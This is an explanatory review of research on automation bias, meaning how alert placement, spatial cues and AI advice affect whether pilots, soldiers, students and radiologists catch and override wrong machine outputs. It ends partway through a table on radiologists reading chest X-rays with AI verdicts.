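# How interface design affects whether operators notice and override wrong automated alerts

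## What does it mean to notice a wrong alert and override it?

An automated alert is a machine output, such as a message, sound, light or mark on an image, signalling that something needs attention. It may also name a place, a cause or an action. Pilots receive alerts from flight computers, plant operators from alarm systems, doctors from prescribing software, and security analysts from programs that scan network traffic. Most alerts in well-built systems are right. When one is wrong, safety depends on the person at the display noticing the error and overriding the alert. Designers cannot make every alert correct, but they choose its position, wording, timing and frequency, and each of those choices may affect whether people notice the wrong ones.

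Failing to override a wrong alert can be fatal. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) cite the case in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* because the operators went along with the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect.

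### The terms, in one cockpit

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a series of experiments, describes a scenario that illustrates most of the relevant terms. A pilot is flying a twin-engine airliner when there is a loud bang. The aircraft starts to handle badly, and the pilot smells smoke. The flight computer flashes a message that the No. 1 engine is on fire and recommends turning it off. But the engine gauges show that the No. 1 engine is normal and the No. 2 engine is failing.

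The flashing message is the alert, and the gauges are the raw data, meaning the instruments, image or scene that the machine's output is based on and that a person can check it against. To override is to act against the machine's output after receiving it, which here means leaving No. 1 running and dealing with No. 2. To do that, the pilot has to look at the gauges, notice that they disagree with the message, decide to trust them over it, and act on that decision under pressure. If any of these steps fails, the good engine ends up off, so the outcome doesn't show which step failed.

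Shutting down the good engine is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong alert or recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the No. 2 gauge might rise into the red while the screen stays blank, and the pilot might fly on without reacting. A pilot who reacts to the gauge despite the missing alert has overridden the machine.

Researchers also distinguish two habits that build up over many flights. Compliance is responding to an alert as directed, and reliance is assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. A pilot who has sat through a dozen false fire warnings may stop reacting quickly to the next one but still fully trust the system when it shows no warning (a later section covers how false-alarm rates affect both habits). However, many studies of people working with AI use "reliance" for any acceptance of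 advice, and "over-reliance" for accepting a machine output that is wrong, whether an alert, a recommendation or a silence.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other available information. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in cockpits with computer displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define it by the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

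Under these definitions, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction shows bias only if contradictory information was available. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as available if a person with the right expertise could, with effort, recognise that it contradicts the instruction. Evidence that would take an unreasonable amount of time or attention to find does not count. Whether a wrong shutdown is the pilot's bias or the designer's fault can therefore depend on how far away the gauges are.

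### The engine-fire simulation

Skitka modelled her scenario on an earlier simulator experiment. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had crews deal with an engine shutdown using either a traditional paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. They also compared working from the checklist with working from memory. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice and shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% of those with the traditional checklist made the same mistake.

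Those percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes an experiment with the same three kinds of checklist, in which twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg short-haul trip in a NASA flight simulator. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand, while the other marked completed items automatically. If the engine fire was part of this experiment, which is plausible but unconfirmed, and if four crews used each checklist, then 75% and 25% mean three crews and one crew. If four errors were distributed at random among eight crews, a split at least this unfavorable to the automated checklist would occur about one time in four. The figures are good evidence that professional crews can make this error, but a poor estimate of how often they do.

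Mosier and colleagues (1992) also drew a broader conclusion than the famous comparison suggests. They warned that crews gather less information about the state of the aircraft when any procedure becomes too automatic, including one they perform from memory. An electronic checklist can add to this danger by encouraging crews to judge the engine's condition from the checklist instead of the engine instruments.

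### What the NASA studies varied

Skitka's five studies with Kathleen Mosier used far larger samples, though the participants were students, not pilots. In the first experiment, 80 students did a simplified flight task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended responses in its own quarter of the screen. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

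The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. People using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people without an aid missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six gives 59%.) On six other occasions, the aid issued a directive that the gauges or map contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Only one person followed none, while 23% followed all six. Yet the aided group did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group.

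Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who did a similar task alone or in pairs after one of three kinds of training. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. Neither the prompt nor working in pairs affected either kind of error. Training that told students they must check every directive did not help significantly either. Training that explained omission and commission errors and how people come to make them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. The failed prompt is discouraging for interface designers, because a standing reminder to check is one of the easiest things to add to a screen.

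These experiments did not show why people followed directives that the gauges contradicted. They might not have looked at the gauges, or they might have looked and trusted the computer more. In three questionnaire studies, Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving people both the computer's directive and the gauge readings. Seventy students judged the engine scenario, 69 judged a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about oil pressure, and 61 judged a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Each student made a series of choices as Skitka varied the risks and the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges. She scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a general preference for computers would push the average above zero. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04.

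When people could see both sources, they mostly followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the gauges, not because they discount what the gauges show. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because reading a vignette that states each source's reliability is very different from flying, and the flight task recorded button presses but not where people looked.

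The questionnaires did show another bias, toward taking action. In the reactor scenario, people favoured whichever source indicated that action was needed. The average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and the gauges looked normal, and −0.38 when the roles were reversed. In the car scenario, they leaned toward stopping the car only when the neighbourhood was safe. Wrong alerts usually prompt an action and normal gauges don't, so some of the apparent deference to machines in the flight task may be a preference for acting when in doubt.

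### Attention as the common cause

Skitka traced both kinds of error to vigilance. Parasuraman and Manzey built a broader account on the same idea in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that brought together two previously separate lines of research. One was on complacency, in which people monitoring an automated system detect its malfunctions less often than they would if they were doing the task by hand. The other was on automation bias in the use of decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

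Every time a pilot checks the engine gauges, it takes time from flying the aircraft. If the computer's messages are nearly always right, most checks turn up nothing new, and a busy pilot has good reason to make fewer of them. Nothing bad happens, so the pilot never learns that they are checking less. Then a wrong message arrives, and the pilot doesn't read the gauges that contradict it. This fits the finding that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It also explains why expertise offers little protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

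Some evidence suggests that competing tasks are not the whole explanation. If Skitka's participants had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They also did not find the session any easier than the unaided group did. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in medical work with no competing task, such as reading computer-interpreted heart traces. People can evidently save effort on checking even when they have attention to spare.

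Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate entirely", because her best-trained group still followed more than two in six wrong directives.

### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

The attentional account fits people who never check, but it fits the Patriot operators less well because they had seen signs of trouble. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first pattern weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, a pilot shows the weak form by following the computer without looking at the gauges. The pilot shows the strong form by reading the gauges, seeing that the No. 1 engine is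 healthy, and still shutting it down on the assumption that the computer is right.

Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no software support, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. Their example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. This improved the answer in 29 cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38.

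Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, and that a person's self-confidence does not settle this. They are answering the objection that deferring may be rational, not biased, for someone who is unsure of their own judgment and has good experience of the machine. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with few gig workers, but still defers to its high-risk label on a gig worker, citing its good general record. The officer ignores a specific reason to doubt the label, however unsure they are of their own judgment.

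Many wrong acceptances are less convincing cases than the loan officer's. Suppose a warning computer picks the right engine nine times in ten, a pilot reading the gauges picks it eight times in ten, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the computer is right about 69% of the time, so siding with it is the better policy, even though the pilot will sometimes shut down a good engine. A single wrong acceptance therefore cannot show whether someone trusts a machine too much. The pathology results suggest excess trust, but the difference between 38 and 29 is too small to rely on.

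The same paper describes a cooperation game, run by Klingbeil and colleagues, that provides better evidence that people will act against their own judgment. Among players who had judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labelled as an AI's. The advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as an expert's.

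The distinction matters for design because moving the gauges closer to the message may help a pilot who wasn't looking at them, but will do much less for one who has read them and still believes the computer.

### Separating caution from discernment

If accepting a wrong alert can be sensible policy, an interface test that counts only wrong acceptances will give misleading results. Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, each alert gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right alerts give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from right and wrong alerts overlap. The person sets a cut-off and accepts every alert that gives an impression above it.

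Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong alerts. It measures how well the person tells them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. A negative c means a general readiness to accept, a positive c a general readiness to reject, and zero means no lean either way. If H is the share of right alerts that a person accepts and F the share of wrong alerts, then

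d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 0.5 is 0, z of 0.9 is about 1.28). The formulas assume that both groups of impressions form bell curves of equal width.

Take three imaginary versions of the fire-warning display:

| Interface | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
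| B | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| C | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 |

For interface A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Their difference, d′, is 1.53, and the negative of their average, c, is −0.51. Interface B has practically the same d′ as A, so it has made people more cautious about every alert, including the right ones, but no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones. A test that used only wrong alerts would not reveal this, because it would show only that wrong acceptances fell from 40% to 25%. With interface C, people catch as many errors as with B without the extra rejections of true alerts, so only C has improved discernment.

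Making operators more cautious can still be worthwhile. With 100 right alerts and 100 wrong ones, A produces 50 mistakes (10 right alerts rejected and 40 wrong ones accepted) and B produces 45. With 180 right and 20 wrong, A produces 26 and B produces 41. Whether B is an improvement depends on how often the alerts are wrong and on whether a missed fire is worse than a needless shutdown.

The engine-fire result cannot be broken down this way, because it shows only what crews did with bad advice. Skitka's first experiment does allow an estimate. Aided participants responded correctly to about 94% of the events that the aid handled properly and followed about 65% of its wrong directives, which gives a d′ near 1.2 and a c near −1.0. These figures are only indicative, because they are based on group averages and some of the correct responses would have come from watching the gauges. They suggest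 that participants could tell good directives from bad to some degree but were very ready to accept both.

### Three meanings of "spatial"

Designers often tie an alert to a place, hoping this will help. The term "spatial" covers three separate properties, and an alert can have any of them without the others.

An alert can be spatial in three ways. It can appear near the raw data, as when a fire message is shown beside the No. 1 engine gauges instead of on a central screen, so the operator sees the evidence while reading it. It can mark the location of the suspected event, for example with a red outline around the left engine on a camera view of the wing, or a box around a suspicious patch on an X-ray. It can also have a fixed position in a layout. Operators can recognise a fire lamp before reading its label if it is always in the same place on the panel, left for No. 1 and right for No.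 2. Output is non-spatial if its position carries no information, as with a score, a sentence, an icon or the newest line in a message list.

A fixed lamp may be far from the gauges that would confirm its alert. The outline on the camera view moves with the image, so it has no fixed place on the screen. A sentence printed beside a gauge is near the evidence but doesn't point to anything in it. Some designs have a fixed position, are near the evidence and point to it, as when the border of the No. 1 gauge turns red. If such a design outperforms a text message in an experiment, the result alone cannot show which of these properties caused the improvement.

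The three also plausibly affect different steps of an override. A fixed position should mostly help pilots recognize the alert faster. Nearness makes the alert easier to check, which could raise d′ by bringing contrary evidence into the pilot's view. It could also lower c if a warning placed on the instrument seems to have the instrument's authority. Joachim Meyer's experiment on proximity bears on that possibility. Marking a place with a box draws attention there, but risks suggesting that people need not look elsewhere.

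## Are people more likely to follow a wrong alert that is placed on the scene itself?

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students judge a visual signal in a task that resembled controlling a production process. They also saw a warning indicator, either on or off, that was meant to help them. Meyer varied how valid the warning was and how close it appeared to the signal. The students partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to non-valid ones until the end of the experiment. Non-valid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the same display as the signal.

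A failure to look cannot easily explain that last result. The students in Meyer's study had more trouble ignoring a bad warning when it was part of the signal, even though anyone who looked at one would also see the other.

Meyer's students could also learn that a non-valid indicator was useless, whereas a cockpit alert is usually right. Most of the experiments that come closer to the cockpit situation use visual search, in which a machine points out one object among many and is occasionally wrong.

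### Head-mounted cues and the threats they leave unmarked

A soldier looking for hostile targets can read a cue on a hand-held screen or see it in a head-mounted display, which lays computer graphics over the view ahead. Yeh, Merlo, Wickens and Brandenburg compared the two in *Head Up Versus Head Down* (2003). Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, describe a comparison of this kind in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in the headset helped them more than the hand-held cue did when it was right, and did more harm when it pointed at something that was not a target. (Warden and colleagues credit the comparison to the 2003 paper in one place and to a 2001 paper by Yeh and Wickens in another, so the 85% figure could belong to either.)

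Soldiers who used the headset cue were also worse at detecting other dangerous targets that the system had not marked. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, which means keeping attention on one source of information for longer than is sensible and so missing something elsewhere or neglecting another task. For example, a driver absorbed in a phone call may fail to see a hazard on the road.

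Tunnelling can cause a person to miss a worse threat a few degrees away from the marked target, even when the cue is correct. Missing the unmarked threat is an omission error, whereas following a wrong cue is a commission error. A designer could fix one without affecting the other.

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reviews experiments by Yeh and colleagues in which people looked for ordinary targets, which the system cued, and for a rare but more important one, a nuclear weapon, which it did not. The cues helped people find the ordinary targets but drew attention away from the weapon. When the cues were sometimes wrong, people did worse on the cued targets but focused less narrowly on the cued locations, possibly because they trusted the cues less and looked around more. In the 2001 experiment, they still accepted a wrongly cued object as the target 40% of the time.

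Earlier research on aircraft found a similar pattern. Some head-up displays, which project symbols onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, place symbols exactly over the things they represent, such as a line along the real horizon. Warden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that these displays were particularly helpful but made pilots worse at detecting outside events that the display did not show.

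However, moving a cue from a handheld display to a headset changes several things. The soldiers keep their eyes on the scene, the symbols cover part of it, and the arrow turns with the head. Any of these changes could have caused their extra errors. Warden and colleagues reduced this problem by showing every cue in the same headset and varying what it conveyed.

### An arrow, a map and a picture

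Their 56 participants, all psychology students, sat facing 48 objects arranged on shelves, tables and the floor across a 180-degree view. Each object was made of five coloured toy blocks, and many of the objects looked alike. At the start of each trial, the headset showed a picture of one object for five seconds. The participant then had to find that object in the room, look straight at it and press a button.

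The students searched with no help and with three kinds of cue. A green arrow pointed towards the target however they turned their heads. A minimap, fixed in the headset's view, showed the room from above with a yellow box around the target. An icon kept the picture of the target in view throughout the search but didn't show where the target was. The cues were always right for half the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other 28, who were told in the instructions that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

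Warden and colleagues explain the value of a cue with a simple model of search. Suppose that a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. Let *n* be the number of objects, *T* the time to inspect one and reject it, and *a* the time to confirm the target and respond. On average, the person finds the target halfway through, so

unaided search time = a + nT/2

An arrow that points straight at the target leaves one object to inspect:

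search time with arrow = a + T

They estimated *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33 seconds from an earlier study with perfect cues. With 48 objects, search should take 4.6 + (48 × 0.33)/2, or about 12.5 seconds, without help and 4.6 + 0.33, or about 4.9 seconds, with the arrow. The saving, (n/2 − 1)T, is about 7.6 seconds and grows with the number of objects, so a pointing cue helps most in crowded scenes. The arrow actually saved about 10 seconds. The new data suggested that inspecting an object took closer to 0.40 seconds, which would give a saving of 9.2 seconds.

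For the minimap, the model adds a penalty to a + T because the user must also work out where a spot on a flat plan lies in the room ahead. An icon user still has to search, but can skip objects that are obviously the wrong colour or size. If there are *x* of those, the time is a′ + (n − x)T/2, where a′ is the time needed to compare the candidate with the picture and respond. In the experiment, the minimap was faster than unaided search and slightly slower than the arrow, while the icon was slower than no cue at all. Since skipping objects can only shorten the search, the extra time must have gone into comparing objects with the picture.

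In the model, overriding the arrow with full confidence also takes about four times as long as accepting it, which makes overriding unattractive. Accepting the arrow takes 4.9 seconds, of which *a* makes up 4.6. The person could spend nearly all of the remaining 0.3 seconds checking. Someone who doubts the marked object and suspects that the target is missing must inspect everything to be sure. Warden gives the time for that as *a* + *nT*, which is 20.4 seconds here.

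### What happened when the cue was wrong

On the wrong-cue trials, Warden and colleagues replaced the true target in the room with a look-alike that differed from it in two respects, such as colour and shape. The arrow and minimap marked the look-alike. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that stood for "object not present".

Students answered correctly on 89% of trials when the arrow was right and 13% when it was wrong, an error rate of 87%. With the icon, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%, an error rate of 57%. (One sentence in the paper gives 57% as the share of correct answers in the icon condition, but the accuracy figure and a later reference to a 60% error rate contradict it.) The error rate with the minimap was almost the same as with the arrow. The difference between arrow and icon was very large by the usual statistical standards, although each cue was wrong on only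 two trials per student.

The previous section's measures of discernment (d′) and caution (c) apply here if a correct answer on a right-cue trial counts as accepting a good cue and an error on a wrong-cue trial counts as accepting a bad one. For the arrow, d′ is about 0.1 and c is about −1.2, meaning that students accepted nearly everything it pointed at and could hardly tell the target from its double. For the icon, d′ is about 0.7 and c is about −0.5, so students were both more discerning and more cautious. These values are rough because they come from group averages, and on some wrong-cue trials students may have chosen an object that the cue had not marked.

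Warden and colleagues' data show that students sometimes checked the cue, although the paper interprets the errors as automation bias, in which people "blindly" followed it. Students took longer to respond when the cue was wrong, even with the arrow, which suggests that some noticed a problem and chose the marked object anyway. Students whose cues were always right could have scored 100% by obeying them, but their accuracy with the best cue was 92%, so they must have checked some of the time and occasionally rejected a correct cue.

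Poor memory could account for part of this. A student using the arrow had to compare the marked object with a picture that had disappeared several seconds earlier. A student who checked the look-alike carefully but mistook it for the target because they remembered the picture badly would still be counted as showing automation bias. Warden and colleagues allow for ordinary mistakes by subtracting the unaided error rate, which they put at about 30%. This attributes roughly half the errors with the icon, and most of those with the arrow, to the cue. But the unaided rate comes from all the unaided trials, and the true target was in the room in most of them. Unaided students might have made considerably more errors when only a convincing look-alike was present.

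The icon also had an advantage unrelated to location. On its "wrong" trials, the object was missing from the room, but the headset still showed an accurate picture of what the students had studied. The arrow, by contrast, directed people to the wrong object. The students with the icon therefore had a correct reference to check against, and were not directed toward any particular mistake. They still chose an object more than half the time, which shows how hard the look-alikes were to detect. The experiment is strong evidence that a cue that pinpoints a wrong object is dangerous, but weaker evidence that an equally false non-spatial cue would be safer.

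Showing the picture along with the arrow would be one way to test whether the extra errors came from fading memory. If they did, a student who could see the picture while inspecting the marked object should catch most of the doubles. Warden's later experiments included such pairings, but her analyses of wrong cues left out the icon because people used it so differently from the other cues.

### Is it the scene, or the location?

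Warden and colleagues expected the arrow to be the most dangerous cue because it was the most vivid and the easiest to use. The comparison with the icon fits that expectation, but the comparison with the minimap does not. The minimap was a small plan fixed in the headset's view, and its yellow box marked a symbol on the map rather than an object in the room. People still followed it to the wrong object about as often as they followed the arrow. Both cues singled out one object. On this evidence, marking a location encourages people to accept it, whether or not the mark is on the scene itself.

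The position of the cues mattered little by comparison. Showing them in the centre of the headset's view or 12.6 degrees lower made no overall difference to speed or accuracy, although students found objects on the floor more accurately with the lower cue. The distance was small, so moving a message and a gauge together from opposite sides of a cockpit could still help. The finding also does not directly conflict with Meyer's result, because Meyer compared a separate warning with one built into the signal.

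The arrow was the better cue overall, despite its errors. In a set of 12 searches with ten right cues and two wrong ones, the reported rates imply 2.8 mistakes with the arrow and 3.1 with the icon. The arrow was also about 15 seconds faster each time. If people's behaviour stayed the same, they would make fewer mistakes with the arrow until about 23% of cues were wrong, but they would probably change their behaviour as a cue became less reliable.

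However, counting all mistakes equally favours the arrow, which produced fewer mistakes than the icon when the cue was right and more when it was wrong. If picking a false target is more than about one and a half times as bad as missing a real one, the icon does better on accuracy at this error rate. A false pick might be far worse than a miss for a soldier choosing where to fire, while a warehouse worker who picks the wrong box may only have to walk a little further.

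### Adding a second cue

Warden's dissertation tested whether two cues together would work better than one. Its pairings included a general cue, such as a map, with a precise one, such as a line from the centre of the view to the target. The first experiment has data from 47 people, who searched outdoor scenes on a very wide desktop monitor for rocks, logs and pieces of metal or plastic. In the second, 33 people searched similar scenes in an augmented-reality headset that could show only part of the scene at a time. Both experiments had a block in which cues were right 83% of the time. Wrong cues marked another object in the scene, and the true target was always present elsewhere.

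The desktop experiment also tests the search-time model, because Warden varied the number of objects. As the number rose from 12 to 37, search time rose from 3.9 to 6.3 seconds without a cue and from 2.8 to 3.6 seconds with one. The model predicts the steep rise without a cue and no rise with a cue that points precisely, but the average with a cue included icons, maps and wrong cues, all of which leave some searching to do. Warden suggests that people were also checking other objects or looking out for the rarer target.

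| Experiment and cue | Errors when cue was right | Errors when cue was wrong | Errors with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden and colleagues, arrow | 11% | 87% | about 35% |
| Warden and colleagues, icon | 20% | 57% | about 35% |
| Warden, location cues, desktop | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| Warden, location cues, headset | 3.3% | 51.0% | 24.8% |

In both of Warden's experiments, people were about twice as likely to make a mistake with a wrong cue as with no cue. In the last two rows, errors with a wrong cue rose from 25% to 51% with the headset, but unaided errors rose in nearly the same proportion. The rise therefore doesn't establish that headsets make people more likely to follow a wrong cue. The headset search was harder in general, with a larger scene and a narrower view of it, which could account for most of the difference.

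Errors with wrong cues were much less common than in the toy-block experiment. The type of machine error probably explains much of the difference. A near-perfect double of the target, with no true target in the room, is much harder to reject than a different object when the real target is present. A luggage-screening study by Chavaillaz and colleagues found that people detected threats more accurately when the machine's false alarms fell on objects that looked noticeably different from the threats, which supports the idea that the type of error matters. An experimenter can therefore make the same interface look safe or dangerous by choosing which mistakes the machine makes.

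When the cues were right, having two reduced errors from 4.0% to 1.6% in the desktop experiment's imperfect block. When they were wrong, two cues did not do significantly more harm than one in either experiment, although the desktop results were in that direction. Drawing also on a third experiment, in which participants moved through a virtual landscape, Warden concludes that a second cue slightly increased automation bias. Each cue was wrong in only one of every six trials, so these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate effect.

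The headset experiment also repeated the comparison between cues on the scene and cues on a map. Warden tested the line to the target, an arrow and a minimap, and found no significant difference in how often people made errors when the cue was wrong. People were fastest with the line, so the experiment did not show the earlier pattern, in which the most helpful cue harmed performance most when it was wrong.

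Warden's experiments did not clearly show tunnelling either. On some trials, an explosive device appeared near the ordinary target, and participants knew that finding it took priority. In the desktop experiment, they missed it 47.7% of the time when the system cued the ordinary target and 43.5% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The desktop cue that came closest to producing tunnelling was the line to the target, but its effect fell just short of statistical significance. In the headset experiment, participants missed 64.5% of the devices, again with no reliable difference between cued and uncued searches. The devices were easy to miss even without a cue, and too few appeared for a firm conclusion. The earlier military findings of tunnelling may still hold, but these experiments give them little support.

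### Trained operators

Nearly all the people in Warden's experiments were students. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty military personnel who were formally trained to detect undersea threats. This work involves inspecting sonar scans of the sea floor for dangerous objects, often for hours and often without finding any. In the simulation, software highlighted likely locations of these objects on the scan, but it sometimes highlighted harmless objects and sometimes missed real targets.

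The participants did the task four times while staying awake for more than 24 hours, once without the software and three times with it. With the highlights, their detection accuracy held steady as they grew more tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and their trust in the software fell. Unreliable confidence is a problem in this job because operators must rate their confidence in every detection, and commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to investigate. A tired operator might accept false highlights no more often than a rested operator but be less able to say which acceptances were doubtful.

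The study shows that trained people can use imperfect marks on a scene for a long time without their detection performance collapsing. It cannot show whether marking the scan made false alerts harder to reject, because the software gave no alerts in any other form. It also does not cleanly compare highlights with no highlights, because participants worked without the software only when they were most alert.

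### Seeing through walls

Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, started from the opposite expectation to Warden and colleagues. They reasoned that matching a flat map to a real building takes mental effort, which people under time pressure cannot then use to check the machine's advice. They expected that placing the advice in the building would free that effort and help people catch errors.

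They tested this with 32 participants in a real two-storey building. Each participant wore a headset and had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would get them a cup soonest. The time for each machine depended on the walking distance, at one metre per second, and the queue, at 15 seconds per person. For instance, a machine 40 metres away with one person waiting would take 55 seconds, while one 20 metres away with three people waiting would take 65 seconds.

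One display was a 2D minimap with symbols for the machines and queues. The other was an "X-ray" view that drew the building's interior at full size over the real walls. It showed the machines as cubes, with human figures queuing at them, even when something stood in between. Participants used each display with and without suggestions from a simulated AI, for eight trials in each combination. In each set of eight trials with suggestions, the AI suggested the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once. Its average score was 0.75, with one point for the best machine and half a point for a middling one.

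The results went against the hypothesis. Each set included three middling or worst suggestions, and accepting one counted as over-reliance. Participants accepted 1.41 of these per set with the X-ray view (roughly 47%) and 0.72 with the minimap (roughly 24%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the X-ray view led mainly to over-reliance. In interviews, some participants said they were more inclined to trust suggestions embedded in the building because of their realism.

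But participants also rejected good advice more often with the X-ray view. They turned down a suggestion in favour of something worse on 1.63 trials per set, compared with 0.84 with the minimap. Both kinds of mistake nearly doubled. If all these rejections involved the five best suggestions, which is at best approximately true, d′ falls from about 1.7 with the minimap to 0.5 with the X-ray view, while c hardly changes, from −0.1 to −0.2. So participants mainly became worse at telling good suggestions from bad, and only slightly more willing to accept suggestions overall.

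To argue that participants over-relied on the AI, Liu and colleagues compare them with someone choosing at random, who would accept 0.75 wrong suggestions per set and reject 4.25 correct ones. X-ray users accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer correct ones than this. Their choices therefore matched the AI's more often than random choices would, but people who can see the machines and queues do not choose at random. Someone who misjudges a route may also choose the same wrong machine as the AI without being influenced by it.

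The X-ray view made the basic task harder even without AI advice, which suggests a simpler cause. Without AI, the median score was 0.88 with the minimap and 0.66 with the X-ray view. Participants said that overlapping human figures made queues hard to count, and that a machine just behind a wall looked close even when the route to it was long. More X-ray trials also ran out of time.

Liu and colleagues also compared each display with its own no-AI baseline, so differences in difficulty between the displays do not fully explain the AI's influence. With the X-ray view, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 0.16 and right ones raised it by 0.20. With the minimap, neither made a significant difference. Most participants said they used the minimap to make their own choice first and then consulted the AI. With the X-ray view, they often started from the AI's suggestion. The X-ray view seems to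 have made people depend on the advice by making the raw data hard to read, which is a different mechanism from advice gaining authority by appearing in the scene.

That dependence was also partly reasonable, because the X-ray users, who relied on the AI more, stood to gain from it. Their median score without the AI was 0.66, below the AI's own 0.75, and it rose to 0.70 with the AI. The median for minimap users was 0.88 both with and without the AI. However, participants did not know the AI's score and received no feedback during the test.

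The timing results are also ambiguous. With the AI on, participants took 13.0 seconds with the X-ray view and 12.1 with the minimap. Liu and colleagues subtracted the time X-ray users spent turning to find the first two machines, which left 11.2 seconds, and suggested that these users had thought less carefully. But they did not subtract search time for the minimap, and people may well have been assessing the first machine while looking for the second. Participants' confidence was about the same in every condition, so X-ray users showed no sign of realising that they were doing worse.

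The X-ray view's one clear benefit was that participants made fewer mistakes when pointing to the machine they had chosen than they did with the minimap. Someone who picks the right exit from a plan on the wall can still run the wrong way, so a display on the scene may help people act on a decision even if a map is better for making it.

The minimap marks the AI's choice on a plan and the X-ray view marks it in the building. Both displays are spatial, so the experiment does not compare spatial with non-spatial advice. It also does not isolate the effect of placing the suggestion on the scene, because the way queues and distances were shown changed too. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to keep the same map and queue symbols in view and change only how the AI indicates its choice, for example from a highlight around one machine to the words "machine B".

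## Does marking the suspect area on a medical image help readers catch AI errors?

Radiology comes closer to such a test, because a program can give the same verdict on the same X-ray with or without a box around the suspicious area. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with chest X-rays. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan for each one. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer.

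One of the researchers had chosen every verdict in advance, though the radiologists thought they were trying out several AI programs. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the film, and an experimenter read it aloud over a video link. The verdict was wrong for the same 12 films each time. Four films with cancer were labeled "Normal" (AI misses), and eight without cancer were labeled "Abnormal" (AI false alarms).

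The first session had no AI. In two later sessions, the radiologists saw only the AI's verdict. In one, the experimenter told them that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in the other, that the company would delete it. In the last session, the experimenter again told them that the result would stay on file, and every "Abnormal" verdict came with a thin white box around the suspicious region.

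One radiologist suspected the study's real purpose, so the analysis covers only the other five. The table shows estimates from Bernstein and colleagues' statistical model of how often they made the wrong decision.

| Session | AI missed a cancer (4 films) | AI gave a false alarm (8 films) | AI right, cancer present (41 films) | AI right, no cancer (37 films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 22.7% |
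| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% | 4.9% | 10.3% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
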